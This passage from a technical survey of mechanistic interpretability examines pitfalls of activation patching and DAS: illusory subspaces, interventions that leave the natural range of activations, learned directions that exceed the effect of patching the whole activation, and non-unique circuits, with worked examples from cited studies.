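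The IOI direction worked on new prompts but rarely changed the answer. Patching the fact directions flipped many more answers, but Wu and colleagues object that DAS trained each direction on a single pair of facts and the researchers tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer. Neither experiment found an illusory direction that would pass both of the checks Wu and colleagues recommend.

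### What the two sides agree on

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and got nearly the same results, with an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP layer. They also found an accuracy of 48% in the output of layer 8's attention heads. Both groups therefore conclude that attention heads supply the name order and that this MLP layer contributes little or nothing.

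Makelov and colleagues found that the MLP activations differed clearly between the two name orders along the null-space part of the direction. Wu and colleagues go too far when they say that the activations carry hardly any information about the order, because DAS accuracy measures whether a patch can change the answer, not whether the information is present.

Both groups also expect directions like the learned MLP direction to be common in MLP layers. They disagree about what we can conclude from such a direction. Wu and colleagues consider its existence a fact about the geometry of the network and compare the three-neuron example to computing x as x − x + x. We can describe the input as reaching the output through the third neuron, or through one of two other paths that normally cancel.

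The same description works for an MLP layer. We can replace the disconnected direction n and the dormant direction d with their sum and their difference. On ordinary inputs, the activation varies equally along both, but they push the output in opposite directions, so their effects cancel. A patch along only one of them changes the output because the other no longer cancels its effect. Patching the whole layer changes both, so their effects still cancel and the patch cannot reveal them.

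Makelov and colleagues accept that this explanation is possible but think it is unlikely to be the best one. It would require almost perfect cancellation in every idle MLP layer between two communicating components, but most circuits seem to involve only a few components. A stronger reason to prefer their view is that the random layer contains an equally effective direction, so the cancelling paths need not be something the model learned.

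The disagreement is therefore partly about what the patch is meant to show. Patching along the learned direction does change the model's output, so it may be useful for controlling the model, but it is not good evidence of how the model processes ordinary prompts. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), kept the word "illusion", even though Geiger had joined as a co-author. It also says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset, which is close to one of the objections in the reply.

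Both versions recommend using DAS in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking more than the final output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) adds another precaution by searching for subspaces whose values are nearly independent of one another, instead of those with the largest patching effect. In the three-neuron network, the sum of the first two neurons always determines their difference, so the method should not separate the sum from the difference. The paper gives this as a reason to trust its patches but does not test it on illusory directions.

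### Leaving the normal range of activations

The illusion works because patching creates an activation that the network never produces on its own. In the three-neuron network, every natural activation has the form (x, 0, x), but the patch gives (3, 2, 1). Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which also never occurs naturally, but it differs from the natural activation (5, 0, 5) only in the first neuron, which has no influence on the output.

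*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such departures are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill the unit disc. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In general, patches of individual coordinates always stay within the natural set only if it contains every combination of the values that the coordinates take. If a combination is missing, a researcher can build it from a natural activation by patching in one coordinate at a time, and some patch along the way must leave the set.

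This proves that altered activations can depart from natural ones, but not that they typically do. Grant and colleagues therefore tested three common methods on language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and using a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to patch. All three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because some departures are harmless.

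A change is harmless to a computation if adding it to any relevant activation does not change the result. Changes in the null space of the next matrix are harmless, as are some changes whose effect is removed by non-linear layers. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 5 to 2 has no effect, even if 2 does not normally occur alongside the other values.

Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. A change that has no effect on the final output can still alter activations in the layers in between and mislead someone studying those layers.

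Grant and colleagues use a small network to show how a departure can do harm. It receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three ReLU neurons:

- Neuron 1 computes ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5).
- Neuron 2 computes ReLU(h₂ − 0.5).
- Neuron 3 computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network chooses class A if the three results add up to more than zero. There are two natural activations for each class. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

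| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds in both cases, but in the first it succeeds only because of neuron 3, which is never active on natural inputs. Like the illusory patch, the first intervention produces the expected answer in a way the network normally does not.

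Grant and colleagues also moved the changed activations to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations. The network then stopped choosing class A, and they take this as confirmation that the original success depended on leaving the natural range. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nearest point is the average of the two class A activations, and the network does not assign that average to class A.

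Such a departure can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. After the intervention on the first B activation, the network outputs C when the signal exceeds 0.75. For any of the four natural activations, the signal would have to exceed 1.25. A researcher who tested only weak signals would see the expected answer, A, and miss the change.

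### Keeping patched activations natural

Grant and colleagues propose a penalty on unnatural activations during DAS training. For each patch, they collect natural activations in which the variables have the values the patch is supposed to produce. They average these activations and penalise the patched activation for differing from the average in position or direction. The original penalty compares whole activations, and a modified version compares only the subspaces DAS has assigned to variables.

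In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty in the original form brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the accuracy of DAS. The modified form was tested only on artificial data with ten classes and two known variables. Training with the penalty alone reduced the distance from the natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy remained above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training. Across training runs, accuracy on these classes tended to be lower when the patched activations were farther from the natural ones.

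The penalty discourages harmless departures as much as harmful ones, and a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues do not have a general way to tell which departures are harmful. The penalty also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, which may not exist if two variables always change together.

In the three-neuron network, the original penalty would favour the direction in which the data vary, (1, 0, 1)/√2. When we patch from x = 5 into x = 1, the natural target is (5, 0, 5). Patching along this direction reaches the target exactly and gives the correct output. The illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1), at a distance of 4.9 from the target, and patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), at a distance of 4. The penalty would therefore remove the illusion, but it would not isolate the part that the network uses, because the favoured direction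 still includes the disconnected first neuron.

The penalty should make the search fail in GPT-2's idle MLP layer. Replacing the whole layer's activation with a natural one for the other name order hardly changes the answer, so DAS should not find a patch that stays close to natural activations and still changes the answer much. Running DAS with the penalty on both the trained layer and the random one would test this prediction.

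## Learned directions that have more effect than the whole activation

In published results, patching along one learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation, even though it replaces only part of that activation. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tested ways of finding directions on 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after "The author near the senators". Directions learned by DAS typically had two to three times the effect of the whole activation. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reported a score of 109.8% for a learned sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b, although patching all the activations in the same layer scores exactly 100%.

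Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain such results in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Most activations contain a direction that has more effect than the whole activation, and some training objectives reward DAS for finding it.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Suppose we patch from prompt A into prompt B. Let Δ be A's activation minus B's, and let the output be the logit of A's answer minus the logit of B's answer. The gradient w describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. To a first approximation, moving the activation by a vector v changes the output by w·v. Patching the whole activation moves it by Δ, so the effect is w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 moves it by (d·Δ)d, so the effect is

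(w·d)(d·Δ)

Summed over a full set of orthogonal directions, these effects equal the dot product w·Δ, which is the effect of the whole activation. One direction's effect therefore exceeds that of the whole activation exactly when the other directions together push the output the opposite way.

The direction with the largest effect lies in the plane of w and Δ. Let θ be the angle between w and Δ, and let d lie at an angle φ from Δ towards w. The effect is |w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ), which equals ½|w||Δ|(cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)). This is largest when φ is half of θ, so the best direction bisects the angle, and its effect is

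(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)/2

This is more than w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way. For vectors of length 1, the effects are:

| Angle between w and Δ | Whole activation | Best direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| 85° | 0.09 | 0.54 | 6.2 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | – |

For the 60° case, let Δ be (1, 0) and w be (0.5, 0.87). The best direction is (0.87, 0.5), and patching along it moves the activation by (0.75, 0.43). The rest of Δ is (0.25, −0.43), which has an effect of −0.25. The two prompts have the same second coordinate, so patching the whole activation does not change it. Patching along the best direction does change it, and the output is sensitive to that change.

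When w and Δ are 90° apart, the best direction is an equal mix of a direction that varies without affecting the output and a dormant one, as in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. So their illusion is the extreme case of a much more common effect. In their three-neuron network, w and Δ are about 72° apart. Patching the whole activation from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the best direction changes it to 9.3.

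Large angles are likely in high dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of 0.022. At that similarity, the best direction would be 23 times as effective as the whole activation, provided the whole activation had a positive effect. If the network uses the difference between the prompts, w and Δ are related, but much of Δ may still have nothing to do with the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the end of the network on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, 97% of the squared length of Δ comes from the component perpendicular to w.

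A high-dimensional space also lets the search tilt d towards w. Suppose we restrict d to the span of Δ and seven random directions, which is eight of 2,048 dimensions. At 80°, the best direction would then have only about 1.03 times the effect of the whole activation, instead of 3.4 times.

DAS has to use the same direction for every pair of prompts. If all pairs have the same two answers, w hardly varies, and the formula still applies with the average Δ. If the answers vary, a single direction may have less effect than the whole activation. Suppose w and Δ are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. The whole activation has an effect of 1 on each, but no single direction averages more than 0.5. In the IOI task with twenty different names, the best single direction had less effect than the whole activation in every model. With 16 directions, DAS had more effect than the whole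 activation in every case.

### What the training objective selects

Testing this explanation requires knowing how much effect the network itself produces. The answer depends only on the activation at the last position after the last layer, so patching that whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this the total effect. They compared the effects of learned directions with the total effect in fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks. This gave 1,168 usable combinations of model and task.

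They trained DAS from the same random starting directions with either cross-entropy, the usual objective, or a squared error that penalises any departure from the total effect. Cross-entropy rewards a higher probability for the expected answer, so it keeps rewarding a larger effect until that probability is close to 1.

When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases, and its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When trained with the squared error, its effect differed from the total effect by a median of 3%. Longer training changed little, so the excess did not come from stopping too early. The squared error is minimized by matching the total effect, so the close match doesn't show that the direction is faithful. It does show that a direction matching the network's own effect usually existed, although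 training with cross-entropy did not find it.

The angle also predicted how large the excess could be. For tasks with two answers, the formula gave the largest effect of any single direction to within a median of 2–6% in thirteen of the models. The prediction needs no trained direction, but it needs gradients from the trained network, so it cannot be made in advance. We can say in advance only that some excess is possible unless w and Δ are parallel.

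In 1,124 of the cases, some single direction reliably exceeded the total effect. DAS with cross-entropy failed to exceed it in only 28 of these, and the failures also support the explanation. All but one came from sentences in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) in which a word such as "ever" requires an earlier word such as "no". The answer to be replaced in these pairs was always "ever", which the models gave a probability of only about 0.5%. Lowering its logit further can greatly increase the logit difference but hardly changes the probability of the expected answer. It therefore barely reduces the cross-entropy, and DAS mostly left that part of the possible effect unused.

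In 2026, Bao and colleagues proposed a related explanation, that maximising the probability of an answer encourages overfitting. They suggested instead matching the whole distribution of next tokens to the one the model produces on the other prompt. When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the final activation, it mostly removed the excess, with median effects between 0.91 and 1.06 times the total. Individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95, so distribution matching does not guarantee the right effect even there.

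### When the excess might be real

Patching one direction can also legitimately have more effect than patching the whole activation. Suppose the prompts differ in two features, with Δ = (1, 1) and w = (2, −1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, but patching only the first feature has an effect of 2, because the second feature actually has an effect of −1. A researcher who had isolated the first feature would be right to report an effect of 2.

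Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether the choice of noun explains the excess, using six tasks from CausalGym on whether a verb is singular or plural. The original pairs often changed the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". When they changed only the number, the excess stayed about the same, with median effects of 1.20–2.14 times the total, compared with 1.17–2.09 for the original pairs. Changing the noun but not its number had no effect on average. This rules out the choice of noun as the explanation, but not some other property that always accompanies the plural.

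Testing on new prompts does not remove the excess either, because a direction can push the output too far on every prompt. On facts about cities, people and objects, DAS still exceeded the total effect on test prompts in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a sentiment direction on one sentence template and tested it on others, its median effect fell to 0.83 times the total. The excess disappeared mostly where no single direction could reliably exceed the total effect.

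### Sites inside the network

Earlier in the network, a single position usually carries only part of the information, so the total effect is no longer the right reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead measured the effect of patching the whole activation at the same position and layer. Such a patch requires no training and transfers everything the network computed there.

Whole-activation patching can itself miss a site that matters only in combination with another, like one input to an AND gate. Each site was therefore also patched together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, to measure what the site added. The larger of the site's two effects served as a stricter reference. The second patch made little difference, and where it gave a larger effect, the increase was typically 0.002 times the total effect.

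In six models with up to a billion parameters, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even under the stricter reference. Most of these effects were small (the median was 0.04 times the total), but about one in ten was above 0.43. A map of DAS results can therefore include sites that the network does not measurably use for the task.

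Changing the training objective helps only if its target suits the site. Directions trained with a squared error toward the total effect still had more effect than the whole activation at most sites, because that target requires a change at one position to reproduce the effect of changing the entire prompt. Bao and colleagues' objective has the same problem. Among 4,630 sites where the whole activation had no significant positive effect, directions trained with their objective had a significant effect at 3,720, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. Training with a squared error toward the whole activation's effect removed most of the excess.

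The clearest evidence for the geometry comes from directions that were not trained. Summed over the sites, the effect of patching along the average difference between the two kinds of prompt was 0.88 times that of patching the whole activation. The ratio was 0.93 for the average gradient and 2.11 for the direction halfway between these two directions. This comparison left out IOI, where the kind of prompt does not determine the answer.

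### The role of attention

The same geometry applies to attention. A head's attention to a position depends on a score, which a softmax turns into a weight. Let g be the gradient of that score with respect to the activation at the position. Patching the whole activation changes the score by about g·Δ, while patching along the best direction changes it by (g·Δ + |g||Δ|)/2. If the head does not respond to the difference between the prompts, g·Δ is zero, but a learned direction can still raise the score by |g||Δ|/2.

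Such a rise can have a large effect because of the softmax. A position with 1% of a head's attention gets about 50% if its score rises by 4.6. The patch can therefore make the head read from a position it would otherwise almost ignore.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much of the effect depends on changes in later attention weights by freezing all of those weights at their values from the unpatched run. Freezing removed 58% of DAS's summed excess effect over whole-activation patching, but only 10% of the effect of whole-activation patching. At the 4,300 sites where only DAS had an effect, freezing removed 75% of it. The share that ran through attention was larger in tasks with words like "ever" than in tasks with singular and plural verbs.

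These patches may activate the kind of hidden pathway that Grant and colleagues warned about, even if they are not unusually large. Patching along one direction never moves the activation further than replacing the whole activation does, so a researcher cannot rule out the problem by checking only the size of the change.

The first-order argument also works least well for attention, because the softmax responds non-linearly to large changes. At 4,894 sites, DAS had more effect than the formula's maximum, so the formula did not set an upper limit. Freezing attention removed 85% of DAS's effect at those sites. The formula still helped to rank sites by their excess, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. The attention formula predicted where effects would run through attention no better than simple measures such as the length of Δ.

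Another exception was Gemma-2-9B, which limits its final logits with a non-linear function. The angle predictions for this model were off by a median of 28%, and the best direction's effect significantly exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks. When Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the limit, this happened in none of them.

### Published rankings

The comparison with the whole activation changes what CausalGym shows about DAS. Arora and colleagues had concluded that DAS consistently found the directions with the most causal effect. They also suspected that much of its advantage came from training on the model's outputs, so they adapted the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang had used for probes. They replaced the real answers with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she", and measured how much better each method did on the real task. The results for Pythia-1b were:

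| Method | Effect (log odds) | Advantage over the control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 |

The control removes DAS's lead but does not show how much effect the network produces at a given site. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore divided the published scores by those for whole-activation patching. DAS scored higher than whole-activation patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740.

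They also found that the released code had swapped the token positions of the two sentences, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected this and reran those tasks on the five smallest models. The difference of means rose to 96–98% of the whole activation's score and the probes to 96–100%, while DAS stayed at about two to four times that score. The simpler methods therefore recovered nearly all of the effect that the network produces on these tasks, and DAS's higher score is not evidence that it finds the feature more precisely.

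Much of CausalGym's analysis still holds. The paper traced how Pythia-1b uses a word like "No" at the start of a sentence to predict "any" much later. The information passes through "that" and an auxiliary verb before reaching the main verb, and whole-activation patching confirmed this path. But DAS also produced 1.1–1.4 times the total effect at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where patching the whole activation produced at most 0.06 times the total effect. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect there.

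The sentiment study provides weaker evidence that a learned direction can have more effect than the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran Tigges and colleagues' code on seven models with three random starts each. Pythia-1.4b scored 114.7%, but the 95% interval ran from 85% to 137%. No model was reliably above 100%, so the original 109.8% may reflect the small number of test prompts and the selection of the best layer.

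Other benchmarks mostly count how often the patched model gives the expected answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) found that DAS was best at locating the variables a model uses, and that SAE features were no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) later reported that non-linear methods substantially improved results on that benchmark.

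Accuracy cannot show that a learned direction has more effect than the whole activation when patching the whole activation already gets every answer right, but it can in other cases. In 555 of the 1,103 cases where DAS exceeded the total effect at the final activation, its accuracy was significantly higher than the network's own accuracy on the original prompts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers using DAS take a low training loss as sufficient evidence that the network implements the proposed algorithm. That inference is unsafe if DAS can outperform the network. It remains unknown whether the non-linear methods locate variables better or only exceed the whole activation's effect by more.

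### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever researchers report the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole activation at the same site, alone or together with one other part of the sentence.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, do not treat the excess as stronger evidence about the site.
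3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

In each case, they also freeze attention to see how much of the learned effect depends on it. The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. The first five rows below are for the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the last is for a different sentence. All effects are multiples of the total effect:

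| Site | Learned direction | Whole activation | Learned, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Final activation | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | 0.01 |
| "very", layer 12, other sentence | 0.49 | About 0 | 0.43 |

Almost all of the excess at "cherished" runs through attention, but none of it does at the final activation, because no attention follows. The last row shows that a learned direction can also have a large effect at an apparently unused site without relying much on attention.

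The reference does not suit every task. In RAVEL, an editing test, a good direction should do better than the whole activation, because replacing Paris's whole activation with Tokyo's would change the language as well as the country. The reference can also miss a contribution that depends on three or more parts of the sentence together.

Even with a suitable reference, the check measures the size of an effect, not whether the network uses the direction. The name-order direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's residual stream has more effect than the whole activation, so it would fail the check despite the good evidence for it. Their illusory direction in the three-neuron network would pass because its effect only equals that of the whole activation.

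## Several circuits for one behaviour

An explanation may not be the only one that fits, even if it has the right effect at the right site. If many parts of a network can each produce a behaviour, testing only whether a circuit reproduces that behaviour does not show which part the network uses. Overparameterization makes such alternatives likely by leaving room for them.

The two-neuron network with outgoing weights of 1.5 and 1.5 is a minimal example. Suppose the behaviour is to give a positive output whenever x is positive. Either neuron does this alone, and so do both together. All three circuits pass the test, although the network uses both neurons.

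### Counting circuits

In a larger network such as GPT-2 small, the graph that circuit searches usually use has 32,491 connections between components, and there are about 10¹⁹³⁷ ways to choose 1,000 of them. A test that marks 1,000 prompts right or wrong has only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results, or about 10³⁰¹, so on average about 10¹⁶³⁶ circuits share each result. This does not show that several circuits get every prompt right, because almost all of them might get many prompts wrong.

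In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) develop this argument into a proof that two circuits with little overlap can both reproduce a model's answers. They assume that each component adds its own amount to the output regardless of which other components are present, so a circuit's effect is the sum of these amounts. If there are more circuits of a given size than distinguishable sums, at least two circuits must have almost the same effect. If there are far more, at least two of the circuits with almost the same effect must also share few components.

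Like the simple count, the proof shows that the two circuits match each other but assumes that they also match the full model. The count also guarantees a match only while there are more subsets of components than possible effects. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers, which form 2¹⁵⁶ subsets. With 156 test prompts and only two distinguishable outputs for each, there are already as many possible effects as subsets. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a network contains several working circuits.

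### Every candidate in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every candidate. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

They tested two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit passed if it computed XOR without errors after they removed the rest of the network. An interpretation then had to assign a logic gate to each neuron by dividing the neuron's activations into zeros and ones, and the gates had to fit together in the same way as the neurons. These requirements leave a lot of freedom. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we draw the line between 0 and 1, and AND if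 we draw it between 1 and 2.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its variables. A match passed if swapping values between inputs always had the same effect in the network as in the algorithm (an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%).

With the circuit-first strategy, 85 circuits passed, averaging 536 interpretations each. With the algorithm-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. The number of circuits overstates the disagreement, because adding an irrelevant connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But the matches for two different algorithms do conflict about what the network computes.

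Widening the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Both effects fit the argument from overparameterization, since a wider network has more spare capacity and extra tasks use some of it up.

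Evidence from larger networks is limited. Méloux and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last layers. These layers had only three neurons each, so the result shows that the ambiguity persists with realistic data, but is weaker evidence that it persists at realistic widths.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The algorithm-first strategy becomes even less selective when it allows more complicated matches between the algorithm and the network. DAS only rotates the activation space before swapping values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* considers replacing the rotation with any reversible map φ. The researcher applies φ to an activation, replaces some of the resulting numbers with those from another input, applies the inverse of φ, and runs the rest of the network.

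Sutter and colleagues prove that some φ then matches any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
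- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input has its own activation, φ can map each activation to the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. Because some activation produces each possible output, the inverse of φ can map the patched values to an activation that produces the algorithm's output. The map φ itself then carries out the algorithm, so its success is not evidence of how the network works.

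A rotation cannot act as a lookup table in this way, because it preserves all distances and angles between activations and has only 120 adjustable numbers in 16 dimensions. It therefore also misses any variable the network stores non-linearly. For example, no single direction contains a variable that depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign.

Sutter and colleagues compared a rotation with a non-linear map on a small network that received two pairs of objects and output whether both pairs contained equal objects or neither did. With the rotation, the match was much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stored the intermediate results. With the non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those results were stored.

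They also matched an algorithm for the IOI task to Pythia models with random weights, with 100% accuracy, although these models cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. But the maps failed when the test prompts contained names that were not in the training prompts. As with probes that memorize words, testing on truly new cases reveals much of the problem.

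Rotations gave a more sensible result, since their accuracy in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model rose during training along with the model's own ability. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason to prefer rotations, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

The best reason to prefer linear maps is evidence about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a variable in a pretrained large language model that has both a causal role and a non-linear representation, although there are examples in small recurrent networks. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations were less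 prone to this than more flexible linear maps, but failed on tasks that needed the flexibility.

### All subsets of twelve neurons

Researchers can't test every circuit in a language model, but they can test every subset of a small group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) took groups of 12 MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each.

The questions took two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", the model has to work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and gave them their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. This often flipped the model's preference from Scar to Simba, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then looked for disjoint subsets, which have no neuron in common,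 that each flipped the answer alone:

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, with disjoint flipping subsets | Smallest flipping subset for The Lion King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 neurons |

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the intermediate answer. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen, so the comparison is exploratory.

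Addition can explain the pattern, since the neurons' effects were nearly additive. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.5, any six neurons flip the answer, so the group can be split into two halves that each flip it alone. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so disjoint subsets are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Whether such subsets exist depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

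Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual tests without carrying any information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the two cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin did not change.

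This is because these activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of only 0.12 between questions. Zeroing them mainly showed the effect of removing a steady signal. The model's answer depended on that signal being present, but the experiment gave no evidence that it helped the model choose Paris over Stockholm.

### Nearly separate circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits that perform a whole task. Their search uses gradient descent to learn which of GPT-2's connections to keep, and sets the others to zero. After finding one circuit for the IOI task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

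The two circuits, A and B, had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps of 5–11%. When they ran the search 20 times on IOI without the penalty, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in all of them.

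They conclude that several mechanisms for the task are present and active in the normal model, but their own ablation gives a reason to doubt this. When they removed circuit A from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections remained. If A and B were the two inputs of an OR gate, B would have kept the model working. Either the 96 connections A and B share are essential, or the rest of the network interferes with B. In both cases, B's success in isolation does not show that it can replace A in the model.

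A circuit's success in isolation can be misleading. Chen and colleagues started from 11 connections that their circuits shared and found a much smaller circuit of three connections that reaches 86.7% accuracy on its own. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to attention head 10.7, and then to the output. But head 10.7 is the copy suppression head, which lowers the score of the correct name in the intact model.

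The circuit cuts the head off from the inputs that tell it where to attend, so the head probably attends about equally to every word. In a sentence that mentions John twice and Mary once, it would suppress "John" more than "Mary", which leaves "Mary" as the answer. If so, the circuit gets the right answer from a component that normally works against that answer.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether any part of this small circuit is indispensable. Removing all three connections from the circuits they had already found lowered the average accuracy to 52.3%. When they instead excluded the three connections from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% on the full task. The search did succeed when they ran it separately for each of the two sentence patterns in the data, and they took this as evidence that no connection is essential. However, the right name always comes first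 in one pattern and second in the other, so a circuit for a single pattern can succeed by position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice.

Some of the variety among circuits arises because the usual test is lenient, and a stricter test leaves fewer alternatives. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared two training objectives on IOI. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

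### Redundancy or an unstable method

When searches find different circuits for the same behaviour, the network may have several ways to do the task, or the search may give inconsistent results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on the method as well as the model, and notes that researchers seldom report its uncertainty. The simplest way to measure that uncertainty is to repeat the search under the same conditions.

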